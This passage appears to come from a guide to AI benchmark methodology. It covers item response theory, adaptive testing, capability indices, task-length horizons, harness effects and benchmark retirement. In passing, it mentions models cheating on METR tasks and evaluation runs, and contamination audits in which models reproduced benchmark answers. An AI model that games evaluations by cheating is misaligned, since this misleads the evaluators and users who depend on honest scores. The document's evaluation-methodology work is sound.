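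Evaluators can measure a change in difficulty by running some unchanged models on both the old and new versions of a benchmark. Suppose a model scores 80% on the old items and 65% on the new ones, and a later model scores 72% on the new ones. The later model is 7 points better on the same items, though it would look worse if we compared its 72% with the earlier model's 80%. The earlier model's 15-point drop may be larger than the change in difficulty alone would cause, because that model may have trained on the old items. The best models for this check are therefore those that finished training before the old items appeared.

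### Item response theory

A strong model learns nothing new about itself from easy questions, and neither does its evaluator.

 Almost any strong model would answer them correctly, so the results do little to show how strong this one is. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for educational tests, makes this idea precise. The chance of success depends on the gap between a model's ability and an item's difficulty, as in the regression that Keller and colleagues recommend. A common version adds a third value, the item's discrimination:

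*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and *a* is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

The formula also gives the amount of *information* an item provides about a model's ability, which is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*). The table applies both formulas to a model with an ability of 1.

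| Item | Difficulty | Discrimination | Chance of success | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | 1 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Too easy | −1 | 2 | 98% | 0.07 |
| Too hard | 3 | 2 | 2% | 0.07 |
| Weakly discriminating | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.06 |

The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A standard error of 0.2 therefore requires total information of 25, which takes 25 well-matched items or about 350 of the easy ones. Most items in a saturated benchmark are too easy for the leading models, so even a large benchmark may measure their ability poorly.

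### Choosing items to suit the model

*Adaptive testing* uses these formulas to choose the items that provide the most information about each model. It suits evaluators who test many models of different abilities, or one model many times during training. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used the results of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every item in six benchmarks. Their software gives a new model one item at a time. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the unused item that provides the most information at that level. A correct answer usually leads to a harder item and a wrong answer to an easier one.

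The team tested the method on saved versions of six open models from different points in their training. They compared each version's rank on one benchmark with its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. With 100 items, the two ranks differed by an average of 16.9 places when the items were random and scored by ordinary accuracy, and by 8.7 when the items were chosen adaptively. With 500 items, the averages were 9.1 for the random items and 8.3 for the adaptive ones, so the method helps most when evaluators can use only a few items.

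Most of the improvement in rank came from estimating ability instead of accuracy, since scoring random items this way already reduced the difference to 10.6 places. Choosing items adaptively mainly made the results steadier. When the software chose the 100 items, a measure of how much scores jumped between successive versions fell from 17.8 to 6.1. On MMLU, the method ranked models better and gave steadier results than random sampling with fifty times as many items.

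Adaptive selection also avoided faulty items, because these tend to have low discrimination and so provide little information. Random sets of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 in the adaptive sets. Evaluators can also stop a test as soon as the estimate is precise enough. For one model on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, this took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

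Adaptive testing cannot fix a benchmark whose hardest items are too easy. It also works less well for a model that is better than all those used to estimate item difficulty. Items that none of the earlier models solved all receive the same maximum difficulty, so the software cannot choose well among them. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimates regularly.

The main drawback is having to collect item-by-item results from many models. Evaluators can then compare models that answered different items, because the models' abilities are measured on one scale. If they update the item difficulties, they also have to recalculate the older models' abilities. The evidence comes from models in training rather than finished commercial ones, but *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same selection rule to safety benchmarks.

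### Combining old and new benchmarks

Combining benchmarks is useful when readers want to follow progress for longer than any single benchmark lasts. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a formula like the one for individual test items, but assigns a difficulty and a slope to each whole benchmark. A model's expected score is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0, and both it and a new benchmark have a slope of 1. Model A scores 73% on the old benchmark, which gives it a capability of 1. Model B scores 88% on the old benchmark, which gives it a capability of 2. It scores 27% on the new one, so the new benchmark has a difficulty of 3. Model C is tested only on the new benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is 3. We can estimate that C is 2 units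 ahead of A, although they were never tested on the same benchmark.

In practice, software fits all the values at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. It takes little work to calculate because most of the scores already exist.

The index tracks METR's time horizons, another measure of progress, fairly well. Its capability scores explained 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. But combining benchmarks does not remove their faults. Many scores come from outside sources that used different scaffolds, and faulty items can hold down the scores of the best models.

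The result also depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes. If it split one benchmark into two similar halves, that benchmark would count about twice as much. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, because these have few high scores.

The index still needs some benchmarks that the leading models have not saturated. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the index. There, a score of 95% on one benchmark gives a capability estimate of 176 with an uncertainty of 4 points, while a lower score gives an estimate of 161.6 with an uncertainty of 0.75 points.

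A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to capture such differences by giving each model four abilities. The single index is useful for tracking long-term trends, but a buyer choosing a model for one kind of work should look at the benchmarks for that work.

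### Measuring the length of tasks

If no set of items can keep up with improving models, evaluators can change the unit of measurement. METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can do, in the time they take people, instead of the percentage of items it solves. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and times people on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and 10% of 16-hour tasks, its time horizon is four hours.

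METR's method is close to item response theory, with human time as the measure of difficulty. Hours have no upper limit and mean the same thing after METR adds tasks, which makes it easier to compare results over time. Most of METR's new estimates in January 2026 were within the old confidence intervals.

However, the set has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If a model solves almost every task, the curve crosses 50% beyond nearly all the data, so the result depends heavily on assumptions. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the analysis lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. The treatment of cheating can change results even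 more, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Raising a benchmark's ceiling by adding longer tasks is expensive because people have to do those tasks too. Timing three people on each of 20 tasks that take 40 hours would require 2,400 hours of skilled work before any model is tested.

### Unsolved problems

Another way to raise the ceiling is to use problems that nobody has solved. Answers to these problems are hard to check because there is no reference answer. Some benchmarks use problems whose solution is an object that software can test, such as a graph with certain properties. Most open problems don't have solutions of this kind, and the checking programs can be wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom note that in July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems from an earlier benchmark of this kind because their checkers were not reliable enough.

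FrontierMath Erdős largely avoids both problems by requiring Lean proofs. Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose the 68 problems for their difficulty and mathematical interest. Each model works offline with a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers and gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems in the official test, and the other four models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Each solution to those three cost more than $300, so none would have counted in the official test. Astra solved the original two in all ten of its attempts at them, which suggests that the low score reflects the budget more than bad luck. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Epoch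 AI reports the extra solutions separately and leaves the score at 3%.

The score may still understate mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean. An OpenAI model's proof about another Erdős problem was 18 pages long in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines long in Lean, mostly because the proof relied on a result that was missing from the Lean library.

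According to Epoch AI, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 originally unsolved problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. If later models may have trained on these solutions, Epoch AI can drop the solved problems and compare all models on the rest. This prevents contamination but also removes earlier models' successes from the comparison. GPT-6 Astra's official score on the remaining 51 problems would be zero, so no later model could score lower than Astra unless Epoch AI ran Astra again.

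### Trials with human users

Some questions are about people as much as models, such as whether an assistant helps programmers finish their work sooner. Evaluators can answer these by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model and comparing the results. They don't need a fixed answer key, because experts can judge the finished work without knowing who used the model.

Such trials are slow and need many participants. If 50% of people complete a task without the model and 60% complete it with the model, a trial needs nearly 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Results are also hard to compare over time, because participants' skill at using models changes and each trial needs a new control group. Trials are therefore a poor way to rank every new release, but they can test whether a rising benchmark score corresponds to a benefit for users.

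### Changing the harness

Evaluators can also change a measurement without changing any items. ARC-AGI-3 puts models in unfamiliar two-dimensional games without instructions, so they must explore to learn the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, and fewer is better.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the day the model was released, reports scores of 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in a harness called Provider Adapter. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two scores also used different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in Provider Adapter. With reasoning turned off, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%.

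OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between actions and summarised the history. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long.

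OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings its products use. ARC Prize prefers to compare every company's models with the same minimal harness. Both positions are reasonable, because a standard harness tests models under equal conditions, while product settings are closer to what customers get. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

Without the labels, the scores are easy to misuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, so the fair comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%, still a very large improvement. The standard harness also separated Astra's six reasoning settings much more clearly, with scores from 17.5% to 62.7%, while scores with the adapter ranged only from 96.7%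 to 99.9%.

### Retiring a benchmark

Retiring a benchmark makes sense when correcting it would leave too few useful items, or when nobody can undo the contamination. OpenAI said it dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because its audit had found many tests that rejected correct solutions, and because the leading models it examined had learned some of the answers in training.

To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every item. GPT-5 had the item's description, fix and tests, and could try different approaches over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and another checked in the strongest cases that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task for some items. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only an item's identification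 number. This is strong evidence that the models were trained on some of the items, but it does not show how much this raised their scores.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, partly because the same method had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there. It withdrew the recommendation in July after judging about 30% of the tasks broken. An informal audit of the whole benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24% of its tasks were unsolvable. Both benchmarks were weakened by taking their tasks from the histories of software projects. OpenAI points out that programmers wrote the descriptions and tests in those histories to collaborate, not to define self-contained tasks. It now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

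Evaluators should audit a replacement benchmark before they recommend it, especially if it was built the same way as the old one. They should also run the same models on both benchmarks for a while so that they can link the old and new scores. Retiring a benchmark ends its series of comparable scores, but the old results can remain available with a warning. Epoch AI still shows its SWE-bench Verified results under the label "Flawed".

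### What a published score should state

Readers can interpret a score only if they know how the evaluator produced it. Adamczewski and Bloom list what announcements of AI results in mathematics often leave out, including failed attempts, costs and human help. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* is an example of how to document a test. It describes the hardware used and checks the setup by reproducing OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4.

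A published score should state:

- the version of the benchmark, the number of items and any items the evaluator left out
- the exact version of the model, its reasoning setting and the date its training data end
- the harness, including tools, memory, internet access and limits on time, tokens and money
- the number of attempts per item, how they count towards the score, and any attempts outside the official test
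- the number of model variants the developer tested before choosing this one
- the margin of error, and whether it applies to these items or to all similar ones
- the grader, with its error rates for each model if it is an LLM judge
- the known share of faulty items and the highest score a model could reach honestly
- the number of runs with cheating, and the score with those runs counted as failures and as successes
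- whether the models in any comparison used the same harness and limits
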